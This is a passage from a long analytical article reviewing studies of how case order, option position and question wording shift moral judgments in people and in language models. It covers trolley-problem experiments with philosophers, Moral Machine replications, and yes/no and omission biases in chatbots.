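Order mattered here too. Answers to the second problem moved towards those given under the opposite wording, as if the first wording still influenced people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman use this against Mandel's suggestion that people read the numbers as minimums. They argue that if this were so, the framing effect should have been just as large the second time, because the wording means the same in either position. They also argue that experts on framing should know that the numbers are exact. The first argument isn't conclusive, because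 someone who reads the numbers as minimums may also want to match their earlier answer.

#### Reflection, familiarity and expertise

Half of the participants were told to think carefully. Before each answer, the questionnaire asked them to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case", then made them wait 15 seconds. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case against 49.

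Instructions to reflect changed people's verdicts. Those who received them rated the two trolley cases the same 39% of the time, compared with 54% for those who didn't. But the order of the cases and the wording of the disease and nuclear problems affected both groups equally.

Among the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the other philosophers. The same was true of philosophers who knew about framing effects, or claimed expertise in them, on the disease and nuclear problems.

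If anything, order affected professors who specialised in ethics more than other philosophers. The specialists rated the two trolley cases the same 26% of the time when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% for all other philosophers. The difference may be due to chance, because the comparison included only 99 specialists and was one of many that Schwitzgebel and Cushman made. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that order affects specialists much less.

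A later study was slightly more favourable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. In one, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. The question mentioned either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed, and this wording clearly affected laypeople but not philosophers. But Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that correcting for the number of tests would make the laypeople's result non-significant too. The disease problem affected both groups, and it was the only scenario with a significant effect on philosophers by the researchers' strict criterion.

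#### The doctrine of double effect again

The 2015 experiment did not reproduce the effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine was endorsed by 59% of philosophers who saw Switch first and 62% of those who saw Push or Drop first. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −12 to +6 points, which, for this group as a whole, rules out the 16-point gap of 2012.

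But the questionnaire had changed. The disease and nuclear problems now came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, half the participants were told to reflect, and half saw Drop instead of Push. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original without knowing of the earlier research. Their answers also showed almost no difference, but with so few people the data are compatible with a gap of 16 points. The 2012 finding about principles may be real, but it needs another replication before anyone relies on it.

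Seeing Push rather than Drop did affect whether people endorsed some principles. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who saw Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who saw Drop, although the two cases are equivalent under the doctrine. The difference among philosophers was in the same direction but smaller, and could be due to chance.

### Does it matter outside the questionnaire?

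Some critics replied that if order has no lasting effect on what philosophers think, it is unlikely to affect their work. Schwitzgebel answered on his blog, The Splintered Mind (2015), that he and Cushman never claimed a permanent change. They claim that the opinions are unstable and may change from one occasion to the next, which is worrying enough if philosophers use them as evidence.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka has suggested that the order in which the profession encountered trolley cases may have shaped its views. Many philosophers think it permissible to divert the trolley even when the side track loops back, so that the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. They encountered this case after Switch. Otsuka taught undergraduates a bridge case and then a looping version of it before they had heard of Switch, and most of those with an opinion judged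 the killing impermissible in both. He had no comparison group, so this is only suggestive. In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion.

Order effects are a more practical worry in courts, where an early decision can bind later ones. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 1,023 participants, almost all of them laypeople. In one study, 199 people played a judge deciding whether a patient could lawfully end his life on hospital premises so that his organs could save two others. Everyone judged two cases, one in which the patient had multiple sclerosis and one in which he had long-term depression.

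When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 62% granted the application. When it came after the depression case, 39% did, and its average acceptability on a scale from 0 to 100 fell from 58 to 43 (Cohen's d = 0.43). The depression case was rated low in either position (33 and 27). As in the trolley cases, one verdict was stable and the other moved towards it.

Another of the studies had the opposite result. Participants acted as jurors in a case where starving sailors on a lifeboat killed and ate one of the crew. In one version, the captain and the mate killed the sleeping apprentice. In the other, the crew drew lots, the captain lost, and he let the others kill him. Participants rated how reasonable the sailors' legal defence was, again from 0 to 100. When the lottery case came first, judgments of the apprentice case moved away from judgments of the lottery. The defence for killing the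 apprentice was rated 52 when that case came first and 36 when it came second. Guilty verdicts rose from 71% to 82%, a change that just missed statistical significance.

If people only wanted to be consistent, their second verdict would move towards their first, as it does in Switch. The lifeboat result looks more like contrast, since an unfair killing seems worse after a fair procedure. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites an older example of contrast from Parducci (1968), in which a bad deed seems less severe after a worse one. Contrast alone would make flipping the switch seem better after the push, but people judge it worse. Neither explanation covers both results, so it is hard to predict which way verdicts will shift in a new pair of cases.

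When Troop and Lagnado asked jurors in the lifeboat study whether the first case had influenced their response to the second, 61% said no.

### Several dilemmas in one conversation with a model

No published experiment seems to have given a language model Switch and Push in the same conversation, varied their order, and compared the verdicts. Many experiments, including Scherrer and colleagues' survey, rule out case-order effects by presenting each case in isolation. *Think Before You Lie* also tests each dilemma in isolation, and it lists the possible effect of a sequence of dilemmas as something it did not investigate.

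The closest evidence comes from *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which tested 19 model configurations on moral questions about healthcare. The models answered several questions about a scenario, either in one chat or in separate sessions. The largest average difference was 0.39 points on a five-point scale, for a question about responsibility that scored about 4.4 in the shared chat and 4.0 alone. That is about a tenth of the scale's range, whereas ratings of Switch moved by about a sixth of their scale in the 2015 experiment. But the models were answering questions about one case rather than a series of different cases, and averaging over 19 configurations can hide shifts in opposite directions.

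*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reversed the order of questions, for both models and people, in a survey about affordable housing near to or far from the respondent's home. Reversing the order shifted an estimate of how much distance mattered by 0.10 to 0.37 in four models and by 0.04 in people, though the shift in people could be due to chance. The researchers did not compare models and people directly, and they say their results can't show which is more sensitive to order. The human estimate is imprecise enough that the true shift could be as large as the two smallest model shifts. The questions were about attitudes to housing, not about right and wrong.

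A model's earlier answers can influence its later ones because they stay in the conversation as text. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies this outside ethics and suggests that order effects can differ between models, between releases after further training, and between system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). If the same is true of moral questions, a case-order result for one chatbot may not hold for its next version.

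With a model, unlike with a person, experimenters could also edit the transcript so that the model appears to have approved of the push, and then ask about the switch. If the verdict on Switch follows the edited answer, the model is matching what it appears to have said. If the verdict is the same whichever answer the transcript contains, but differs from the verdict on Switch alone, the Push case itself changes the verdict.

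Some experiments present moral choices to a model in sequence but don't isolate the effect of order. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) gives models 3,302 dilemmas that escalate over five steps. In one, someone in desperate need of money finds a wallet and then meets a stranger who claims it. Each step adds facts or raises the stakes, so a changed answer may be a sensible response to them.

Most of the order effects reported for models concern the order of the options within one question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* shows two situations in one prompt, asks which is morally worse, and then swaps their positions. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) puts both the trolley and the footbridge problem to the models, but its "reversed order" variant keeps the case the same and replaces "Answer only with Yes or No" with "Answer only with No or Yes".

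## The order and labels of options: driverless-car dilemmas

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Awad and colleagues reported the results in 2018, based on 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries. Each dilemma offers two outcomes. For example, the car might drive on through a pedestrian crossing and kill three elderly people, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers. The dilemmas vary the potential victims' species (humans or pets), number, age, sex, fitness and social status. They also vary whether the car has to swerve, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

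The researchers summarise the answers with one score per feature, the average marginal component effect. For age, the score is the probability of sparing a group when it is young minus the probability when it is old, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. A score of 1 means always sparing the young, −1 means always sparing the old, and 0 means no preference. People scored about 0.6 for humans over pets, 0.5 for the young over the old and 0.1 for pedestrians over passengers.

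### The dilemmas put to language models

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, presented the dilemmas as text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Each prompt described the two outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked which was better for autonomous driving. Each model received 50,000 computer-generated dilemmas, except GPT-4, which received 10,000 because of the cost. PaLM 2 nearly always picked a case, the GPT models did so about 95% of the time, and Llama 2 about 80%. A larger version of Llama 2 almost never chose a case, so Takemoto left it out.

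The models' preferences were broadly like people's. All but PaLM 2 favoured the larger group, and all but Llama 2, which was close to neutral, favoured humans over pets. The GPT models' scores were closest to people's, and PaLM 2's were furthest away. GPT-4 mostly had the same preferences as people, but stronger ones. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), a follow-up with 52 models, reported GPT-4 scores above 0.9 for favouring humans over pets and of 0.5 for favouring pedestrians over passengers.

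When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it chose to save the smaller group, it often answered, falsely, that this would result in fewer deaths. It gave the same reason when the two groups were equal in size.

### Swapping texts and labels

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first repeated the experiment on Llama 2 and got almost identical preferences. They then changed the presentation in three ways while keeping the same dilemmas:

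- They swapped the labels, so that the outcome printed first was now "Case 2".
- They swapped the texts, so that "Case 1" still came first but described the other outcome.
- They replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

A model that judges the outcomes should pick the same one every time. If it always picks the first option, swapping the labels won't change which outcome it picks, but swapping the texts will. If it always picks "Case 1", either swap will change the outcome it picks.

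Llama 2 failed all three tests. With the labels swapped, it strongly preferred "Case 1" whatever the text under it described. With letters as labels, it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and its moral preferences were almost entirely reversed.

That reversal was suspicious because a model that answers "(B)" regardless of the text has no preference about pedestrians or pets, so its scores should have been near zero. Oh and Demberg traced the problem to the dilemma-generating program, which had distributed the features unevenly between the two cases.

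### How a lean towards one option becomes a moral preference

Suppose a model always picks the first option, Case 1. Of the 8,342 dilemmas that compared a larger group with a smaller one, Case 1 spared the larger group in 6,256, or 75%. The model would therefore spare the larger group 75% of the time and the smaller group 25% of the time, which gives a score of 0.50, and it would appear firmly committed to saving lives. It would also appear to prefer pets to humans, with a score of −0.51, because Case 1 spared the pets in about three quarters of the dilemmas that compared the two.

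More generally, if a model picks Case 1 with probability $q$ whatever the text, and Case 1 spares the larger group in a share $r$ of the dilemmas, then

$$\text{score}=(2q-1)(2r-1).$$

The score is zero if the model has no lean ($q=0.5$) or if the design is balanced ($r=0.5$). An experimenter can't control $q$ but can set $r$ to 0.5 by giving each feature an equal chance of appearing in either position. Psychologists call this counterbalancing and routinely do it with human participants.

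The table compares the preferences a model would show if its answers depended only on a lean towards one case or the other with the preferences that Takemoto's study and the replication found in two of the models.

| Feature | Always "Case 1" | Always "Case 2" | Llama 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | larger | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Species | pets | humans | close to neutral | humans |
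| Sex | male | female | male | female |
| Fitness | fit | less fit | fit | less fit |
| Social status | higher | lower | higher | lower |

PaLM 2's preferences match a lean towards Case 2 on all five features. Its score for larger groups was about −0.3, the score a model would get by ignoring the text and choosing Case 2 80% of the time. Such a model would also give reasons that don't fit its choices. This evidence is circumstantial, because Oh and Demberg did not test PaLM 2. Llama 2's preferences resemble a lean towards Case 1, but it chose Case 1 in only 53% of its valid answers to the original prompt. By the formula, that lean alone would give scores of only about 0.03, so the imbalance explains its "(B)" results much better than its original ones.

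The imbalance can't explain GPT-4's main preferences, which were for larger groups and for humans. A lean towards either case would raise one of these two scores and lower the other, each by no more than about 0.5, and GPT-4 scored above 0.9 on both. The bias is a more serious problem for GPT-4's weaker preferences, and for the choice between passengers and pedestrians, where the program always put the same side in the same case.

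### What balancing hides

Oh and Demberg rewrote the program to balance the features and ran eight models on the new dilemmas. One version of OLMo, a small open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of its answers, and many of its scores were now close to zero. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had preferences on several features, though many of these preferences differed substantially from those in the 2024 study.

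Balancing the order of options removes a false preference but doesn't make the model's answers more consistent. If a model always picks the first option and sees every dilemma in both orders, it spares each group half the time. Its average is then 0.5 and its net shift is zero, but its flip rate is 100%. As with Scherrer and colleagues' averages over question forms, the 0.5 alone doesn't distinguish this model from an undecided one.

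Oh and Demberg therefore also counted how often answers to the same dilemma changed, using four open models from 2023 and 2024. They added several variations that leave the question intact, such as different separators between the parts of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that differed from the answer to the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
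|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Labels swapped | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| Texts swapped | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Double bars between the parts | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| "Can you respond with one word only?" | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| Better "for you", not "for autonomous driving" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |
| "Never ever start your response with 'I'" | 87 | 6 | 34 | 12 |

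Reversing the order of the texts changed Mistral's answers far more than reversing the order of the labels. This looks more like an option-order effect than the preference for a particular label that Oh and Demberg describe, since a model that followed the label would have reversed its choice in both cases.

They also say that a robust model should score 0% throughout, but at the temperature of 0.6 they used, some answers would probably change even if the prompt stayed the same. For Llama 3.1 70B, changing the punctuation altered about 11% of answers, which is a rough upper limit on this random variation. Swapping the labels clearly had an effect beyond that, and swapping the texts probably did too.

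Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer across all 16 combinations of prompt and label style in 12.6% of dilemmas, and no other model exceeded 1.3%. Choosing at random between the two options with equal probability would give the same answer all 16 times in about 0.003% of dilemmas, so even Llama 3 8B, at 1.3%, was responding to something in the dilemmas.

### Which preferences survive

To test whether a model was reliable on any single feature, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 dilemmas per feature in which the two groups differed only in that feature. They counted a dilemma as flipped unless the model gave the same answer to the original prompt, a variation of it, and that variation with letters as labels. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of dilemmas that flipped was 16% for species, 22% for group size, 45% for social status, 59% for age, 59% for fitness, and 70% for sex.

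They treat disagreement rates around 50% as a sign that a model can't tell the options apart. But each comparison involves three answers, and three coin tosses won't all match 75% of the time. By that standard, Llama 3 8B, with rates of 45 to 67%, does somewhat better than guessing, and Llama 3.1 70B is close to guessing only on sex.

Guessing when the choice is between a man and a woman may not be a moral failing either. Someone who thinks their lives count equally has no reason to prefer one, and if forced to choose might well take whichever comes first. We can learn little from these flips about whether a model's moral judgment is sound. Flips between one death and five would be much more worrying.

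To check whether the models misunderstood the task, Oh and Demberg gave them an easy choice between a case that kills a group and one that spares the same group. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters. Llama 2 did so about 90% of the time with "Case" labels but only 51% with letters, about what guessing would give. They conclude that the larger models can follow the instructions but can't weigh several values against each other, and that the smallest struggles with both.

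They say that earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld", including the claim that the models share human preferences or reason about morality at a human level. Their evidence supports this for small models and for most of the weaker preferences. It does much less to undermine the finding that larger models favour humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They also didn't run the prompt variations on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

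Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the original method to 75 model configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size brought the scores about 21% closer to people's. Takemoto refers readers to the 2024 paper for how the dilemmas were generated. If the old imbalance remained, part of the trend could come from larger models relying less on labels rather than having more human values. Takemoto expects other prompts to change the numbers but not the direction of the trend.

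### People and the order of answers

The order of answers affects people, although Oh and Demberg say that small changes in a prompt would not substantially affect people's values, in contrast to those of models. When people read the options on paper, they tend to favour answers near the top of the list. *Testing the Impact of Variations in Administration on the Kessler Psychological Distress Scale* links this tendency to other ways of answering with little effort. When people hear the options read aloud, they tend to favour the last one, according to survey research that *GYROval* (2026) reviews.

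Elections provide some of the clearest measurements of order effects. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* describes a study of the 2014 Texas primaries in which every candidate gained from being listed first, by an average of 5.3 percentage points. In an even two-way contest, that gain corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.12. In New York's 1998 Democratic primary, the gain averaged 6.9 points in the 21 of 79 races where the gain was statistically significant or nearly so, but averaging only those races exaggerates the typical effect.

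The effect on rating scales, such as those from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", is also small. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* found ten studies that compared the two directions. The averages differed by a d of 0.04 to 0.18 in nine of them and by 0.66 in the other. All these figures are net shifts in votes and self-ratings, not in dilemmas about who should die, so they can't be compared directly with the flip rates in the table above.

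### Newer models, both orders

Several recent experiments present every question in each possible order. Option order often has little net effect. Huang and Zhang found that listing a verdict first raised its share by 2.1 points on average, less than the gain on the Texas ballots. But GPT-5-mini's verdicts shifted by up to 23 points, towards the last option in a yes/no question and towards the first when it restated its verdict freely. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas about cultural values. Without an order effect, each position would get 10% of the choices, but for answers associated with Confucian Asia, the first position got 15.6%, one of the largest excesses.

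The order of options can change many individual answers while barely changing the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested one model on social-bias questions in which "unknown" was one of three options. Using a single order changed the share of abstentions by only 0.21 points, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between answering and abstaining depending on the order. Repeating a question in the same order doesn't reveal these switches. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reversed the answer choices on questions where a GPT model had almost always given the same answer. On a third of those questions, fewer than 90% of runs then gave the original answer.

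The same problem affects moral rankings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 126 pairs of wrongs and asked which was worse, showing each pair in both orders. The pairs covered seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. For each model and level, the researchers checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking from worst to least bad. Reversing the order within pairs changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and level. In one of Grok's rankings, physical harm went from the worst of the seven to the second least bad.

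The 26 of 30 is the share of rankings that changed, not the share of individual choices. Each ranking rests on 21 choices, and a change in one close choice can be enough to alter it. GPT-5.2's rankings changed least, staying the same at three of its six levels. All five models ran without reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that reason before answering.

Averaged over both orders and all levels of severity, the answers of four of the five models gave a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much like the ranking most people gave in an earlier study. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets, so someone who saw only the averages would credit these models with a stable moral hierarchy that the separate sets don't show.

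The direction of the option-order effect is hard to predict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measured how strongly an option's printed position affected models' answers to 18 moral dilemmas, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect. With "yes" and "no" as the answers, both Gemini models favoured the option printed first, while every Claude model with a sizeable effect favoured the last, by as much as 0.33 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing the labels sometimes reversed which position a model favoured. The effect was largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided.

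Reasoning reduced the position effect in some models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the effect fell from 0.13 to 0.02 at the maximum reasoning setting. *GYROval* cites earlier work in which neither step-by-step reasoning nor telling the model that the options were in random order eliminated option bias. It recommends presenting the options in every order.

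## The wording of the question: yes or no, act or refrain

An experimenter can reverse a yes-or-no question so that "yes" means what "no" meant before. Anyone with a settled view of the case should then reverse their answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested this with 1,250 people across three studies. They gave language models the same dilemmas, which makes this one of the most direct comparisons between people and models.

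### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from not acting over equal or smaller harm from acting. Psychologists have studied it in people since at least 1990, when Ritov and Baron found that ambiguity about a vaccine's risk made people more reluctant to vaccinate. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bias might appear in a model. The model advises going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advises against arranging the same operation for the same patient when nobody has scheduled it.

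A yes–no bias is a tendency to answer "no" (or "yes") regardless of which action the question asks about. A bias toward "no" is easy to mistake for omission bias, because most questions ask about doing something, so "no" means doing nothing.

A dilemma in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news report on the study, can distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Suppose your job does many people good, but you can't stand it. Someone who prefers inaction answers "no" to "Do you quit?" and "yes" to "Do you stay?" Someone who prefers the word "no" gives that answer to both questions, and so keeps the job under the first and leaves it under the second.

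Two questions still aren't enough to distinguish a person who stays because the job helps people from one who stays because staying requires no action, since both give the same answers. The experimenter also needs a reversed situation, in which helping people requires an action, such as accepting a job that you would hate but that would help a lot of people. The table shows how four kinds of respondent would answer.

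| What the respondent prefers | Has the job: "Do you quit?" | Has the job: "Do you stay?" | Has the offer: "Do you take it?" | Has the offer: "Do you stay where you are?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people | no | yes | yes | no |
| Their own comfort | yes | no | no | yes |
| Not acting | no | yes | no | yes |
| The word "no" | no | no | no | no |

If $n_1$ to $n_4$ are the shares of "no" answers in the four columns, then

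$$\text{inaction rate}=\tfrac14\left[n_1+(1-n_2)+n_3+(1-n_4)\right],\qquad \text{"no" rate}=\tfrac14\left(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4\right).$$

A respondent with neither bias scores one half on both measures, whatever they think about the job. Someone who always avoids acting scores 1 on the first measure and one half on the second, and the scores are reversed for someone who always answers "no". Asking only the first and third questions doesn't separate the biases, because both formulas then reduce to $(n_1+n_3)/2$.

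### Three studies of people and models

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. The models either gave advice or played the person making the decision. Of the 22, 13 were moral dilemmas and 9 were collective action problems (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The moral dilemmas set the balance of costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The collective action problems set self-interest against the common good, such as whether a household saves water in a drought.

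In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. Respect for moral rules could explain some of these answers, such as refusing to push a man off a footbridge, which obeys the rule against killing. But it can't explain all of them, because Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but much of this may also reflect a preference for inaction. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but when it meant leaving things as they were, the four models chose it 99.25% of the time on average. If altruism required action in half of the problems, the models would choose the altruistic option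 about three quarters of the time overall, and their whole lead over people would come from the problems where that option was to do nothing.

This contrast makes more sense as one between situations, like the job and the job offer in the table. 404 Media explains it as the difference between asking "do you quit?" and "do you stay?", but that can't be right if the situation stays the same, because staying is the inactive and altruistic choice under both questions. It would also mean that the models said "yes" to staying almost every time but "no" to quitting only half the time, which is the opposite of the "no" bias that the same researchers report.

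In a second, preregistered study of 474 people, Cheung and colleagues separated the two biases by rewording the dilemmas so that the same choice sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The models again preferred inaction more than people did. Unlike people, most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the question was reworded.

The published abstract says only that "most" models had the "no" bias. The abstract of the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

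The third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from r/AmItheAsshole instead of those from moral psychology. In one, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether you should stay on it. The models showed both biases, and Dolan reports that people showed neither. The table lists the rates 404 Media gives for people and the four models.

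| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant acting | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant not acting | about 50% | 99.25% on average |
| Yes–no gap in the everyday dilemmas | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points |

Even the model least affected by the wording had a gap about twice as large as people's. If the gap is the difference in support for the same choice under the two questions, then at least a third of the most sensitive model's answers depended on the wording. GPT-4o was one of the four models, so its lack of the "no" bias doesn't seem to carry over to everyday dilemmas, unless its gap favored "yes".

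A person can sometimes answer "no" to both questions without contradiction. According to 404 Media, the everyday questions took the form "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?", where AITA stands for "am I the asshole". Someone who thinks that you may help your roommate or finish your call, and that neither would make you a bad person, should answer "no" to both. But "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" can't both be answered "no", since you must do one or the other. Some of the models' yes–no gap in the third study could therefore be leniency. But people answered the same questions and had a gap of only 4.6 points, so the models would have to be much more lenient than people for leniency to explain the difference. Leniency also can't explain the second study's result if the questions there were about what to do.

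### Fine-tuning as the source

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model before any fine-tuning, the chatbot Meta fine-tuned from it, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments instead. Only the chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases.

All three versions come from the same model, so any differences between them must be due to the later training. Centaur matters most, because it shows that further training doesn't produce the biases by itself. The raw text predictor is weaker evidence, because such models often don't answer in the form the experimenter wants. A model that answers almost at random will show no bias, so its lack of bias may not tell us much about how it would judge if its answers depended on the question.

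Centaur's result is also puzzling. The model was trained to predict people's choices, so one would expect it to share their omission bias, in a mild form. Perhaps it does, and the bias is too small to stand out next to the chatbot's.

The biases may come from how companies collect feedback. Maier told Dolan that they came from aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. People who rate replies usually see one question at a time, so a cautious "no" can look sensible in answer to both "Should I leave the call?" and "Should I stay on it?" The contradiction shows up only when somebody compares the two answers. Maier concludes that developers should test for inconsistency directly, with the methods of cognitive psychology, because ratings of single replies won't reveal it. This account is plausible, but the study tested it on one family of models,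 and Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely" come from fine-tuning.

### A larger test that merges the two biases

Lee and colleagues criticise the 2025 study for using only 13 pairs of vignettes and a few model families, and for testing only conflicts between cost-benefit reasoning and moral rules. They built a larger set from the ambiguous half of MoralChoice, using GPT-5 to rewrite each scenario in two versions with the same two outcomes but opposite defaults. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for your word, and the question is whether you will have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop the friend. The other person was never the decision-maker's superior, because a model might answer "no" out of deference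 to a superior.

A model should answer "yes" and then "no" if it prioritizes relieving the deer's suffering, or "no" and then "yes" if it prioritizes not killing the deer. Answering "no" to both means the deer suffers in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

The table gives the percentage of scenarios with each result for their 13 models, which answered without giving reasons first.

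| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30 | 5 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27 | 8 | 64 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25 | 2 | 73 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22 | 2 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | under 1 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17 | 1 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 15 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11 | 5 | 84 |
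| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 9 | 85 |

The larger model in each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families answered "no" to both versions less often than the smaller one. Lee and colleagues do not claim that this is a general law, because models of different sizes may also differ in their training.

These rates are higher than a user would see on ordinary ambiguous questions, because Lee and colleagues kept only the 218 scenarios, out of 657, on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed. A small OpenAI model played a utilitarian, a Kantian and three others, and a scenario was kept if at least one of them consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. For the first eight models, the average rate of double "no" was 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random draw from all 657. For the five models added later, including Claude Sonnet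 4.5 and Grok 4.3, the rates were 17% and 8%.

The bigger problem is that both of their questions ask about doing something. "No" means inaction in both versions, as in the first and third columns of the job table, so a double "no" can come from omission bias, a yes–no bias or both. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to about 72% of all the questions. A model that ignored the scenarios and answered "no" at that rate would give two "no" answers in 52% of pairs, two "yes" answers in 8% and one of each in 40%. Llama's figures were 49%, 5% and 46%, so there is little sign that its answers reflected a view about deer, or even about inaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to about 59% of the questions, which by the same reasoning would give two "no" answers in about 35% of pairs. It gave them in only 18%, so its answers mostly followed the outcome.

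Position may also play a part, since the instructions always named "yes" before "no". Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards "yes" and Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "no", which fits the earlier position test, where Gemini models tended to favour the first option and Claude models the last. This explanation is only a guess, and a run with the two words swapped would test it.

GPT-4o, the exception in the preprint, leaned slightly towards "yes". Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both versions almost four times as often as "no" to both. Both models went through fine-tuning like the others, so fine-tuning can evidently push a model in either direction. Asking for the reasoning first cut the average rate of "no" to both versions among the first eight models from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of "yes" to both from 6% to 14%.

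A double "no" isn't always a mistake. Someone might think that the decision about the deer is the friend's own, and that it would be wrong either to order the killing or to forbid it. Many philosophers also hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which gives them a reason to treat the two versions differently. Whether omission bias is a bias at all therefore depends on a moral question that the experiments can't settle. Yes–no bias is more clearly a fault, because no moral theory gives a reason to prefer an answer just because it is "no". Cheung and colleagues found omission bias in people, but not yes–no bias.

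### Adding "not"

An experimenter can also reverse a question by adding "not" to a statement. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) does this in 14 ethical scenarios, with pairs such as "They should" and "They should not" followed by the same action. A model that agrees with the first statement should disagree with the second. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models agreed with the plain "should" statement 29% of the time, close to the rates for commercial models from the United States (25%) and China (31%). But the open-source models disagreed with "They should not rob the store" 80% of the time.

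*Syntactic Framing Fragility* treats this as endorsement of robbery, and suggests that the models react to "rob the store" and miss the "not". A general habit of disagreeing would produce the same numbers. The models disagreed with 71% of the "should" statements and 80% of the "should not" statements, so if every reply either agreed or disagreed, they disagreed with both statements in at least 51% of cases. Testing actions that the models approve of, such as returning a lost wallet, could show which explanation is right. A model that misses the "not" would agree with both statements, and a model that tends to disagree would reject both.

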